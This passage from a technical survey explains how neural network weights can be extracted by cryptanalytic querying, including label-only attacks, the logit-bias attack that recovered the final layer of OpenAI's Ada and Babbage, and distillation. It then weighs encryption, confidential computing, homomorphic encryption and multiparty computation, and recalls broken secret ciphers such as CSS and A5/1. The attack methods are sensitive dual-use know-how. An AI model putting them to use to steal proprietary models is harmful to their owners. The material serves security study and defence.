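Any of the versions is equally useful to a thief, because each gives the right answer for every input, runs at the same speed, and can serve as a starting point for further training. Carlini and colleagues therefore measure success by how far the copy's answers differ from the original's. If the owner generated the weights from a secret seed, as in PRANC, the thief does not need the seed to rebuild the finished network.

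A customer can choose inputs on either side of a bend, so a 1993 hardness theorem by Blum and Rivest does not protect the model. They proved that it is NP-complete, and so hard in general, to decide whether a network with just three neurons fits a given list of inputs and answers. Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023) point out in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* that this result concerns an attacker who has to use inputs that someone else selected.

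### Taking a deep network apart

The 2020 attack applies to fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer. It assumes the attacker knows the architecture, can enter any numbers, and sees the model's exact numerical output.

The attacker first moves the input along a straight line and compares the slopes of the model's output on neighbouring stretches. If two slopes differ, a neuron has switched somewhere between those stretches. The attacker locates the switching point by repeatedly halving the interval, as in the attack on HPNN, but here every step requires queries.

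At a bend $x$, the attacker takes a small step of size $\varepsilon$ in some direction $\Delta$, then the same step backwards. For a neuron in the first layer with weights $w$,

$$\frac{f(x+\varepsilon\Delta) + f(x-\varepsilon\Delta) - 2f(x)}{\varepsilon} = g\,|w\cdot\Delta|$$

Here $g$ is an unknown number that depends on the later layers. The left side is zero away from bends because the two changes cancel.

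Suppose a neuron has the weights 3 and −1, and $g$ is 2. A step in the first input gives a reading of 6, a step in the second gives 2, and a step in both gives 4. The first two readings show that the first weight is three times the size of the second. If the weights had the same sign, the third reading would be 8, so they have opposite signs. The attacker then knows that the weights are (3, −1) times some unknown number, and the position of the bend gives the offset on the same scale. Cryptographers call this result the neuron's signature.

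The readings don't determine the sign of the unknown number, and if it is negative, the copied neuron is on where the original is off. For example, $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(6-3x)+1$ gives the same reading at $x=2$ as the original example, but it slopes on the other side of that point. With one neuron, the attacker can see which side is flat, but in a large network neither side is flat because other neurons are on at both sides.

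Once the attacker knows the signs, they can compute the first layer's outputs for any input and use them to recover the second layer the same way. They repeat this for each layer until the last, which has no ReLU and can be recovered by solving linear equations.

| Network (inputs, neurons in each hidden layer, output) | Parameters | Queries | Largest error in the copy's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
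| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 600,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 3 million | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 230,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 370,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |

The network with 100,480 parameters took less than an hour to extract. The deeper networks that Carlini and colleagues extracted are much smaller, because they had to try every combination of signs in most layers. The number of combinations grows from about a million for a layer of 20 neurons to $2^{256}$ for a layer of 256.

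### Larger and deeper networks

Canales-Martínez and colleagues removed this obstacle with a method they call the neuron wiggle. At a bend, the attacker nudges the input in a direction that strongly affects one neuron and hardly affects the others, and then in the opposite direction. The neuron passes the change on when it is on and blocks it when it is off, so the nudge that changes the output more is usually the one that turns the neuron on. The other neurons sometimes cause a wrong result, so the program combines the evidence from 200 points per neuron. Two other methods handle the first and last hidden layers.

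The test used a CIFAR-10 classifier with 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million weights. A computer with 256 cores found all 2,048 signs in 32 minutes. The test took the signatures as already known, so it shows that the previously infeasible part of the attack is now practical, but it does not demonstrate extraction of all 1.2 million weights.

Two problems make signatures hard to recover in deep layers. At any given bend, some of the neurons that feed a deep neuron are off, which hides their weights, so the attacker has to combine several bends and may still have too few equations. Bends caused by even deeper neurons also get mixed in. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2026) found ways around both problems in *Navigating the Deep*, a Eurocrypt paper. (This is a different Liu from the one who attacked ArrowCloak.) Their attack consistently extracts at least eight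 layers of networks trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10, while earlier methods barely managed three at similar widths. They describe it as the first complete extraction that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size.

In 2020, Carlini and colleagues considered only one of their assumptions fundamental, that the activation function consists of straight pieces. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues, Crypto 2026) presents an attack on networks with smooth activation functions, including the sigmoid and the GELU and SiLU functions common in language models. According to a 2025 Nanyang Technological University talk announcement with the same title, the attack requires the function to be close to linear outside a narrow region. GELU, for example, is almost flat well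 below zero and almost straight well above it, so away from zero it closely resembles a ReLU.

Hiding the architecture does not help much either. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen et al., 2026) guesses that a layer has one neuron, then two, and so on, running part of the attack each time. If the guess is too high, the weights recovered for the next layer end in one zero for each surplus neuron, so a guess of 19 for a layer of 16 produces three zeros. In image networks, the positions of the nonzero weights show the size of the filters and how far they move at each step. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma et al., 2026) used such patterns to recover the architecture of every image network it tested, with only a few additional queries.

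### When the service returns only a label

Many services return only the winning category, such as "dog" or "cat". The attacker can take one picture of each and repeatedly halve the line between them until they find a point where the label changes. From there they follow the boundary between the two categories, which is straight until a neuron switches on or off, where it bends. One bend shows only part of a neuron's weights, but several bends from the same neuron determine its signature.

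Carlini, Shamir and three colleagues published a polynomial-time version of this attack in 2025. Their tests used internal information, such as which neuron caused each bend. An outsider would have to compare the bends in pairs to find which come from the same neuron, and the researchers estimated that a simple version of this would take weeks. Chen, Tang and colleagues made the comparison much faster in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026). The first three rows of the table give signatures without signs for a network with 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 neurons. LeNet-5 is a small image classifier.

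| What the attack recovered from labels | Queries | Time | Time with the 2025 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 21 million | 3 minutes | 55 minutes |
| Second layer | 1.8 billion | 4.2 hours | About 1,480 hours (estimate) |
| 26 of the 64 neurons in the third layer | 4.9 billion | 6.6 hours | About 1,080 hours for 25 neurons (estimate) |
| Both convolutional layers of LeNet-5 | 2.1 billion | 12.7 hours | – |

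An earlier attack that could read LeNet-5's numerical scores needed about 164 million queries for the same layers, so the attack took about 13 times as many queries when the model returned only labels. That many queries would be a real obstacle for anyone attacking an online service. Recovering 4,096 weights, without their signs, from the second layer in the table would take seven months at 100 queries per second and cost about $180,000 at a hundredth of a cent per query.

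Ito and colleagues dispute that label-only extraction always takes polynomial time. The 2025 attack needs bends from every neuron, and some neurons hardly ever switch. Take a neuron in the second layer that computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 + 1)$$

where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are outputs of ReLUs in the first layer. Neither can be negative, so the total is always at least 1 and the neuron never switches off. No input produces a bend, but the neuron's output still affects the next layer, and leaving it out spoils the recovery of everything that follows.

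In experiments on trained networks, Ito and colleagues found that the number of queries needed to switch some neurons grew exponentially with depth. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found no neurons that were always on in their trained networks, so the problem may depend on the network. Ito and colleagues also offer a remedy that works out the effect of such a neuron from bends in the following layer. The copy then gives the same answers as the original as long as the neuron stays on, which it almost always does. Their objection therefore applies to the cost of one method and gives owners no reason to feel safe.

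In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026), the same team, Ito, Miura and Todo, later carried out the whole attack on trained networks using only labels. They extracted networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each, and the copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 test inputs, though these inputs were random numbers, not pictures. Their method for finding signs reuses the bends already collected, and it got 506 of 510 signs right on a wider network with 128 neurons per layer. *Normal Alignment* (2026) also improves sign recovery, and its tests used pictures shrunk to 64 or 192 numbers.

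### Defences that changed the measurements

In 2025 Ashley Kurian and Aydin Aysu proposed the first defence designed specifically against these attacks. It adds a penalty during training for differences between the weights of chosen pairs of neurons in a layer:

$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \left\| W_i - W_j \right\|^2$$

The defense makes the neurons more alike. Kurian and Aysu expected them to switch at almost the same inputs, so that each measurement would mix several neurons. According to NC State's *Researchers Unveil First-Ever Defense Against Cryptanalytic Attacks on AI*, accuracy changed by less than 1%. Attacks could extract the unprotected networks in 14 minutes to 4 hours, but failed on the protected ones even after days.

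Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, showed that the attacks had instead failed because the attack program sorted good measurements badly. They took about 1.6 million small steps around the bends in six protected networks, and when the steps were small enough, none switched two neurons at once. The program treated two measurements as coming from the same neuron if about ten of the 784 weights agreed after rescaling. Because the neurons were now similar, it put all the measurements into a single group.

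For example, a rule that needs only three matches would treat neurons with weights (1, 2, 3, 4) and (1, 2, 3, −4) as the same. Wu and colleagues instead find the single factor that best scales one whole list of weights to match the other, then check how much difference remains. Here the best factor is −1/15, which leaves 99.8% of the first list's length unexplained, so the neurons are clearly different. Their program also compares the offsets.

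This change alone raised recovery of the first layer from 0% to 100% in all six networks, which had between 8 and 64 neurons per layer. Wu and colleagues did not extract the later layers, but the usual methods should work on them because Kurian and Aysu had recommended protecting only the first layer. Like ArrowCloak's designers, Kurian and Aysu had tested their defence against an attack that was not adapted to it.

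A service can also round its answers or add noise, which hides the tiny differences the attacker measures. The attacker can respond by taking larger steps. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) tested this on one component of a transformer, with answers rounded to four decimal places. When the step grew from 0.01 to 0.3, a score for how well the recovered weight directions matched the true ones rose from 0.33 to 0.92.

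Giving wrong answers on purpose is not much better. *HE-OFT* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning models under encryption, cites a theorem about a server that answers wrongly with probability $\rho$, where $\rho$ is below one half. The cost of extraction rises by a factor of at most

$$\frac{8}{(1-2\rho)^2}$$

times a logarithm. A service that gives a wrong answer a quarter of the time would multiply the attacker's cost by 32, apart from the logarithm, but it would have few customers left.

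### How far this is from a language model

In the NC State announcement, Aysu says that such attacks "are already happening" and that most commercial AI systems, including ChatGPT, are neural networks. The announcement gives no example of an extracted commercial model. The network with 1.2 million weights is about a thousandth the size of TinyLlama, itself a small language model.

The attacks also depend on precise arithmetic. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that they typically need models that use 64-bit arithmetic, and that they do not apply to the larger 16-bit image networks it studies. In the common 16-bit format, the next representable number after 1 is about 1.001, so rounding can erase a step of 0.0001.

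Language models have a further advantage because their input is text. An attacker can replace one word with another but cannot add 0.0001 to a word, so cannot move the input smoothly towards a bend. The published attacks on transformer components avoid this restriction by querying the component directly. For example, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) studies blocks taken out of the model. A customer of an online service does not have this direct access, but someone who controls the machine may have it.

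### The last layer of production models

Attackers have nevertheless recovered part of some commercial language models. The final layer of a language model turns a list of $h$ internal numbers into a score for every word fragment in the vocabulary. If $g(p)$ is the internal list for the prompt $p$, and $W$ holds the weights of the final layer, the scores are

$$z(p) = W\,g(p)$$

A model may compute tens of thousands of scores from only a few thousand internal numbers, so every list of scores is a combination of the same $h$ columns of $W$. An attacker who collects more than $h$ lists can find $h$ by counting how many are independent, and can recover $W$ except for a change of coordinates. Like the scale of a single neuron, this ambiguity does not affect the answers.

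*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) showed how to rebuild the complete list of scores, which services did not publish, from two features they did offer. Services reported the log probabilities of the few most likely fragments, and they let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen fragments. OpenAI let customers adjust up to 300 fragments at a time, by up to 100 points each.

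Suppose a common fragment has a score of 5 and a rare one has −3, too low to appear in the report. The attacker adds 10 to the rare fragment's score, raising it to 7. Both fragments now appear, and the rare one's log probability is 2 higher. Subtracting the added 10 shows that the rare fragment's true score is 8 below the common one's. Repeating this for the other fragments gives every score relative to the common fragment's.

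The attack extracted the final layer of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20 in queries, and showed that their internal lists had 1,024 and 2,048 numbers. It recovered secret weights from a product in use, but only those in one layer. In a model shaped like TinyLlama, with a vocabulary of 32,000 fragments, that layer holds about 6% of the weights. An attacker cannot run the model with that layer alone, because the layer's input comes from all the layers before it.

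According to *HE-OFT*, providers later withdrew the richer outputs, which made this kind of recovery harder. In the paper's setting, the model's final layer works on 768 numbers that the attacker can compute. The attacker can solve for the weights behind a score with 769 queries if the model returns full scores, but needs between 12,000 and 200,000 if it returns only labels.

### Copying the behaviour instead

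An attacker can get a useful model without recovering the weights by using distillation, which means training their own model on a large number of the original's answers. This does not require finding bends in the original's function, using precise arithmetic or knowing the architecture, and the attacker's model can have a completely different design. Companies have reported large distillation campaigns against their language models.

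The one-neuron network shows how extraction and distillation differ. Suppose an attacker distills it by sending only inputs between 3 and 10 and fitting a straight line to the answers. The line is $6x - 11$, which matches the network exactly in that range, but at $x = 0$ it gives −11 and the network gives 1. Extraction finds the bend, so its copy is right on every input. A distilled copy is good on the kind of input the attacker sent and may be poor on others.

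Agreement between two models is therefore weak evidence that an attacker has recovered any weights. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, combined the two approaches by recovering some of the weight directions and training the rest on labels. When they withheld the original weights from one step, the attack found the signs less accurately, but the finished copy still agreed with the original on most inputs.

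Partly recovered weights can still help a user copy a model. On two CIFAR-10 networks, the combined method produced copies that behaved more like the originals than a distilled model did, on three measures. But the copies agreed with the originals on only 56% and 58% of inputs, and Biswas and colleagues used internal information that a real customer would not have.

For a large language model, distillation is the more practical threat because it needs only the model's answers, which the provider has to give to paying customers. The provider can make extraction harder by rounding or withholding the model's scores, without making the product much worse for most customers.

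## Encrypting the weights: measured protection and cost

A standard cipher can protect the weight file, which an intruder might copy from the provider's disks or a customer might pass on. Limiting what a service returns does not prevent either kind of leak.

### Encrypting the file

The usual choice is AES-GCM, which combines AES with a check for tampering, a combination called authenticated encryption. It computes a stream of random-looking bits from the key and a number that the owner uses only once, then XORs this stream with the file. It also computes a short tag from the key and the encrypted data. The recipient's software recomputes the tag and rejects the file if even one bit has changed.

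The tag also helps keep the weights secret. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) considers an attacker who has an encrypted model and a device that decrypts and runs it. Without a tag, the attacker could flip bits in the encrypted file and see how the model's outputs change. With this type of cipher, flipping an encrypted bit flips the same bit of the decrypted weight, and one bit of each weight is its sign. Suppose a model computes $wx + b$ and returns 1.75 for the input 1. After the attacker flips the sign of $w$, it returns 0.25. The difference of 1.5 is twice the weight, so $w$ is 0.75.

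Anyone who has the key can decrypt the file, so an owner who stores the key inside the loading program gives it to everyone who has the program. The design in *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* derives the key from a second key that only software in the protected part of the processor can read. Alternatively, the owner can keep the key on a separate server, called a key broker, which sends it only to approved users.

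*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds encryption to Safetensors, a common file format for language models. It encrypts each weight matrix with its own random key, then encrypts these keys with a master key and stores them in the file's header. The rest of the header stays readable so that programs can find and load single matrices, and a digital signature protects it from changes. The scheme adds about 178 kilobytes to a model with 32 billion weights. To change the master key, the owner only has to re-encrypt the matrix keys.

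The header can also contain rules about who may use the model. The loading program checks some of these rules and the key broker checks the others. A user who controls the machine can remove the loading program's checks, so only the broker's checks can keep the key from that user.

Zhu and colleagues assume that the attacker has the whole file but not the keys, and that the broker is trustworthy. Such an attacker would have to guess a 256-bit key or find a serious flaw in AES-GCM. An option to encrypt only some of the matrices leaves the others without this protection. They suggest that encrypting only the proprietary parts gives strong confidentiality, but they measured the time this saves, not what an attacker could do with the other matrices. Partial encryption is reasonable if the readable matrices come unchanged from a public model. Otherwise, the file exposes trained weights, as many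 locked models do.

### Whether encryption is too slow

Designers of locked models often reject ordinary encryption as too slow. AprilPyone and Kiya (2021), in *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model Using Feature Maps*, write that encrypting and decrypting millions of parameters is "computationally expensive". Their test model, ResNet-18, has about 11 million weights. At 32 bits each, these take up about 44 megabytes, so a program that decrypts 1 gigabyte per second would need about 44 milliseconds.

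Current processors are faster than that. Zhu and colleagues decrypted a 300-megabyte matrix in 0.055 seconds, or about 5.6 gigabytes per second. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) gives a limit of about 13.9 gigabytes per second for AES-GCM on one core of a server processor.

| Model | File size | At 1 GB/s | At 5.6 GB/s | At 13.9 GB/s |
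|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 32-bit weights | 44 MB | 44 ms | 8 ms | 3 ms |
| Llama 3 8B, 16-bit weights | 16 GB | 16 s | 2.9 s | 1.2 s |
| Qwen3-32B, 16-bit weights | 66 GB | 66 s | 12 s | 4.7 s |

Loading an encrypted model can still take much longer than these figures suggest. With CryptoTensors, Qwen3-32B's loading time rose from 21 to 108 seconds in one widely used program. Decryption probably accounts for only about 12 of the extra 87 seconds. When Zhu and colleagues timed the single matrix, copying data and converting it for use in Python took more than six times as long as decrypting it. Better software could avoid much of this copying and conversion. Once loaded, the model generated text at the same speed as an unencrypted one, about 10 tokens per second.

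The objection is stronger if the device has to decrypt the weights for every query, as with Deep-Lock. An extra 44 milliseconds per picture could slow a small image classifier considerably, and a cheap device without AES circuits might decrypt much more slowly. But if the device decrypts the model only once, at startup, even a decryption speed of 50 megabytes per second would be enough to load ResNet-18 in under a second.

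### The decrypted copy

AprilPyone and Kiya also rightly object that a model can be stolen once someone has decrypted it. CryptoTensors decrypts each matrix when the program first uses it and keeps the result in memory. An authorised user doesn't need to search memory to copy the model, because the library's save function writes an unencrypted file unless the user asks for encryption. A few lines of Python should be enough to load the protected model and save an unprotected copy. An intruder with the same access to the machine can do the same.

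A locked model has a similar weakness, because the machine that runs it must also have the key. The lock may be weaker than AES even against someone who has the file but not the key. One version of AprilPyone and Kiya's lock has 2048! possible keys, but when they attacked it, they found a substitute key that gave 89.30% accuracy, compared with 95.21% for the correct key.

### Releasing the key only to approved software

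Confidential computing protects the decrypted copy by running the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends it as a defense against attackers who have already broken into the servers.

Suppose the company wants its model to run on a customer's server. The server starts a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts with keys that the main operating system never has. The processor also computes a fingerprint of the software the virtual machine loads and signs it with a key certified by the manufacturer. The company's key broker checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved program. If both checks pass, the broker sends the model key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine, where the program decrypts the weights. The signed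 report and its verification are called attestation.

Some recent GPUs can join the protected area. In the system Asad and Grunseid tested, the GPU provides its own signed report and releases the keys for its encrypted connections only after the whole chain of reports has been verified. *Amulet* (2025) uses attestation in the same way to send a model key to a user's device, but it disguises the weights before passing them to an ordinary GPU.

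Attestation can also show a customer which model is running without revealing the weights. In a design from *Attestable Audit* (2026), the server program computes a fingerprint of the loaded weights and includes it in the signed report. The customer can trust this fingerprint because the program's code is public and the hardware has confirmed that the server is running that code. An auditor can separately certify how the model with that fingerprint performed in tests.

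But attestation only identifies the program. If the approved program has a bug that lets a user read its memory, the fingerprint still matches and the broker still releases the key.

### What protected hardware costs

Protection slows a model only slightly on an ordinary processor. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) ran Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion weights on Intel processors and found that protection reduced throughput by less than 10% and increased delays by less than 20%. Not using a GPU slows the model much more. *SpliTEE* (2026) tested a language model of about 3 billion weights and found that, compared with an unprotected GPU, a processor was 13 times slower without protection and 14 times slower with it.

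With a protected GPU, the results vary more. *Confidential LLM Inference* measured a loss of 4–8% on an NVIDIA H100. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% for two models. Those percentages are relative to the protected machine's throughput, so the protected machine produced 15.0% and 17.5% less text than the ordinary one. Users also waited 21.8% and 27.8% longer for the first word fragment. The tests covered one type of machine, with Secure Boot, a normal security feature, switched off.

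Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of only 1–3% on newer B200 GPUs with well-configured software, but 30–40% with some standard configurations. They work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology, but they compared protected and unprotected runs on the same machine and explain the difference in some detail. Encryption hardly affects the GPU's arithmetic. The extra time comes from sending instructions from the processor to the GPU, each of which takes about 12 microseconds longer over the encrypted channel.

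In an artificial test, one step of text generation needed about 181 such instructions. Protection increased the step's time from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds when the processor sent them separately, but only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds when it sent them as one recorded group. *EnclaveX* (2026) found a similar communication bottleneck on the H200, which mattered less for larger batches and longer inputs. Training on eight B200s was 10–13% slower with protection because the GPUs constantly exchange encrypted data.

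These studies measure speed but don't test whether the protection holds. Asad and Grunseid describe the weights as encrypted even in the GPU's memory, but *CloakLM* (2026) says someone with physical access could read unencrypted weights from that memory by probing the hardware or bypassing its firmware. If so, the GPU protects the weights from the machine's software but not from a well-equipped person with physical access.

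### Computing with weights that stay encrypted

Homomorphic encryption avoids the decrypted copy altogether. Take a toy version in which the owner has the secret key $s = 123$ and encrypts a weight $m$ as a pair $(a, b)$, where $a$ is random, $e$ is a small random error, and

$$b = a s + 10m + e \bmod 1000$$

With $a = 45$ and $e = 1$, the weight 3 becomes (45, 566). With $a = 210$ and $e = -1$, the weight 5 becomes (210, 879). The customer receives only these pairs. To apply the weights to the inputs 2 and 4, the customer multiplies the first pair by 2 and the second by 4, then adds the results to get (930, 648) after wrapping around at 1,000. The customer cannot read this encrypted answer. The owner computes $648 - 930 \times 123$, which wraps around to 258, then divides by 10 and rounds to get 26. This is correct, since $2 \times 3 + 4 \times 5 = 26$.

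The customer can do the calculation without $s$. In the toy version they could find $s$ by trying all 1,000 values, but real systems use a much larger version of the same problem, a variant of Learning with Errors (LWE). *A Privacy-Preserving UAV-Assisted Secure Wireless Communication and Computing System* (2026), which encrypts both the inputs and the weights, argues that someone who sees only encrypted values would have to solve this problem to read them, because the calculation does not use the secret key.

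The owner must still stay online to decrypt answers, as if running an ordinary service. The owner also has to be careful about what to decrypt, because a customer who sends back the original pair (45, 566) as an "answer" would receive the weight 3. The customer may also want to hide the real answer from the owner, for example by adding a random number to it before sending it, but this would make a stolen weight look like any other answer. The owner would then need proof that each request came from a genuine calculation, which would add overhead.

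Most systems that use homomorphic encryption use it to protect the customer's data from the company. The customer has the secret key and encrypts the prompt, and the company's server applies its unencrypted weights to the encrypted prompt. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states that it does not protect the server's weights. Someone who breaks into that server can still copy the model.

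Leaving the weights unencrypted is popular because it is faster. *Fiona* (2026) explains that the server can then multiply encrypted values by unencrypted weights, and needs the slower multiplication of two encrypted values only in a few places. In *ArctyrEX* (2023), encrypting the weights roughly doubled the running time of a small network for recognizing handwritten digits. *Fully Homomorphically Encrypted Deep Learning as a Service* (2021) reports a roughly tenfold increase, and notes that encrypting the weights also ties the network to a single key.

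Encrypted weights also take up far more space. With the settings in *Cachemir* (2026), one encrypted block holds 32,768 numbers and can take up about 29 megabytes, about 880 bytes per number. At that size, the 8 billion weights of Llama 3 8B would fill about 7 terabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes unencrypted. An owner could reduce the size by encrypting the weights in a form that allows fewer calculations.

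### Measured times for encrypted prompts

The latest running times for language models are for encrypted prompts and unencrypted weights. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that automatically divides the work among several GPUs. The paper compares it with THOR, a 2025 system with a reported time of 602 seconds for the small language model BERT-Base.

| System | Model | Hardware | Time |
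|---|---|---|---|
| THOR | BERT-Base | One A100 | 602 s |
| You and colleagues | BERT-Base | One A100 | 24.6 s |
| You and colleagues | BERT-Base | Eight H100s | 4.9 s |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, 128 word fragments | One H100 | 366 s |
| You and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, 128 word fragments | One H100 | 94.5 s |
| You and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, 128 word fragments | Eight H100s | 25.3 s |
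| You and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, 128 word fragments | Eight RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 s |

These times are much shorter than those of a year or two ago, but still far longer than in normal use. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, an unencrypted model of similar size produced its first word fragment in about 0.05 seconds, compared with 94.5 seconds for the encrypted model on one H100. That is a gap of roughly 2,000 times, but it is only a rough guide because the hardware and prompts were different.

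Operations that are simple without encryption take up much of the running time. The usual scheme, CKKS, can add and multiply but cannot directly compute functions such as exponentials, so the program approximates them with polynomials. Each multiplication also uses up some of the encrypted data's capacity for further calculation. A step called bootstrapping restores that capacity and takes about 19 milliseconds each time on one H100.

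The Llama times cover only reading the prompt. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) distinguishes this stage from writing an answer, in which the server produces one word fragment at a time and must store encrypted intermediate results. In *MOAI* (2026), the listed steps for processing one word fragment with Llama 3 8B take about 24 seconds per layer, or 13 minutes for all 32 layers. Newer systems are probably faster, but a long answer would still take a long time.

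### Splitting the weights between servers

Multiparty computation lets several machines calculate a result together without any of them seeing all the data. To split a weight of 5 between two servers, the owner might give 812 to one and −807 to the other. Each number looks random by itself, but they add up to 5. If the input $x$ is public, each server multiplies its number by $x$, and the two results add up to $5x$.

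If the input is secret too, the servers need help to multiply. Before the calculation starts, a trusted dealer or a separate protocol gives them parts of two random numbers, $r$ and $t$, and of their product, $rt$. To multiply a secret input $x$ by a secret weight $w$, the servers reveal only $d = x - r$ and $f = w - t$, which look random because $r$ and $t$ are unknown. They then use

$$xw = rt + d\,t + f\,r + d f$$

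Each server can compute its part of every term. As with the noise in SLIP, the servers must use new random numbers each time.

No single machine has a key in this arrangement, but two servers that combine their parts can recover everything. The arrangement therefore only makes sense if the servers are run by different organisations that would not cooperate. The customer could run one of the two, but then the owner has to run the other and take part in computing every answer.

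As with homomorphic encryption, many systems protect only the input. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) treats the weights as public by default but also supports split weights. It is 1.24 to 1.50 times as fast as Sigma, the leading earlier system of its type, on BERT and GPT-style models. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) combines splitting with homomorphic encryption to hide the weights from the customer and the input from the server. The server still holds the weights, so this does not protect them from an intruder on the server.

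*FESC* (2026) cites an older system, PUMA, with the claim "Secure inference of LLaMA-7B in five minutes" in its title. Small models can be much faster. The winning entry in one track of a 2026 privacy competition, described in *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026), took less than 10 milliseconds per prediction. But its designers built the model specially for this kind of calculation, and its weights are public.

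### Comparing the methods

None of these methods depends on the network being hard to interpret. AES would protect a file of bank records just as well, and the other methods would work the same way if researchers understood the purpose of every weight. All of the methods leave the model's answers unchanged, apart from small rounding errors, so users who can read the answers can still distill the model.

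| Method | What it hides | From whom | What it relies on | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypting the file | Weights in storage and in transit | Someone with the file and the code | AES, and a key that stays secret | 3–44 ms to decrypt 44 MB; CryptoTensors loads a 32-billion-weight model in 108 s instead of 21 s |
| Confidential computing on a processor | Weights and prompts in use | Someone who controls the machine's other software | Secure hardware and a safe approved program | Less than 10% of throughput, but about 14 times slower than a GPU |
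| Confidential computing on a GPU | Weights and prompts in use | The same, with doubts about physical access | The same, including the GPU | 1–18% of throughput in most tests, 30–40% if badly configured |
| Homomorphic encryption of the prompt | The prompt, but not the weights | Someone who controls the server | A variant of LWE | 94.5 s to read 128 word fragments with Llama 3 8B on one H100 |
| Homomorphic encryption of the weights | Weights and encrypted answers | Someone who controls the machine but lacks the key | The same, and a key holder who decrypts only genuine answers | About 2 to 10 times slower than with readable weights, based on small networks |
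| Multiparty computation with split weights | Weights and prompts | Either server alone | Servers that follow the protocol and do not share their parts | Constant communication; about five minutes for LLaMA-7B, according to PUMA's title |

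## What has happened to secret algorithms, model files and secure hardware in use

A laboratory attack can reveal a weakness in a protection method, but it can't show how long the method lasts in a product that millions of people own. Makers of DVDs, mobile phones and travel cards relied on secret ciphers for years, and what happened to those ciphers is now public. Phone apps and secure servers have a shorter record.

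### Three secret ciphers

The film and electronics industries introduced the Content Scramble System (CSS) around 1996 to control which devices could play DVDs. They kept its cipher secret, but every licensed player had to contain it, including programs that ran on home computers. In October 1999, three programmers released DeCSS, a free program that decrypted DVDs using a method learned by reverse-engineering a software player.

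The cipher was weak. Its key had only 40 bits, so a computer testing a million keys per second could try them all in under two weeks. Once the design was public, Frank Stevenson found a faster attack that recovered a disc's key in about 18 seconds on an ordinary PC.

A5/1, developed in 1987, encrypts calls between a GSM mobile phone and the network. Its general design leaked in 1994, and in 1999 Marc Briceno worked out the complete cipher from a phone. In 2000 Alex Biryukov, Adi Shamir and David Wagner described an attack that finds the 64-bit key in about a second on a PC, far faster than trying every key, given the cipher's output from two minutes of conversation. The attacker must do a large calculation beforehand, but only once. A5/2, a deliberately weaker version for export, was broken in the same month that its design became public.

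The MIFARE Classic is a contactless card used for public transport in places including London, Boston and the Netherlands. It went on sale in 1994 with a secret cipher called Crypto-1. Researchers recovered the design by photographing the chip's circuits and studying the messages between cards and readers, and a full description appeared in October 2008. Trying every 48-bit key at a million keys per second would take about nine years. With the published attack, someone who had listened to one or two attempts to log in to a reader could find the key in less than a second.

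| Cipher | Introduced | Design public | How it came out | Key length | Strength once known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSS | About 1996 | 1999 | Programmers took apart a software player | 40 bits | Broken in seconds |
| A5/1 | Developed in 1987 | Outline in 1994, complete in 1999 | A leak, then analysis of a phone | 64 bits | Broken in about a second, after a large calculation |
| Crypto-1 | 1994 | 2008 | Study of the chip and its messages | 48 bits | Broken in under a second |

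In all three cases, the secret was inside a product that the attackers could buy. The invented company that gives customers its reconstruction program would expose its secret in the same way, and software is easier to take apart than a chip. The Common Scrambling Algorithm, which European broadcasters adopted for digital television in 1994, was implemented only in hardware, and important details stayed secret until 2002, when someone released a program that used the cipher and others extracted the missing details from it.

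Replacing a broken design was slow. The cards' manufacturer, NXP, issued a hardened MIFARE Classic that still worked with existing readers, but researchers broke it too, in 2015. A transport operator that wants a different cipher has to replace cards and often readers as well. Kerckhoffs wanted to avoid this difficulty by putting all the secrecy into a key that could be changed.

The evidence for these cases is strong because the people who recovered each design published it, and others could test it on real discs, phones and cards. The dates are less certain because they are when each secret became public, and someone may have privately worked it out earlier.

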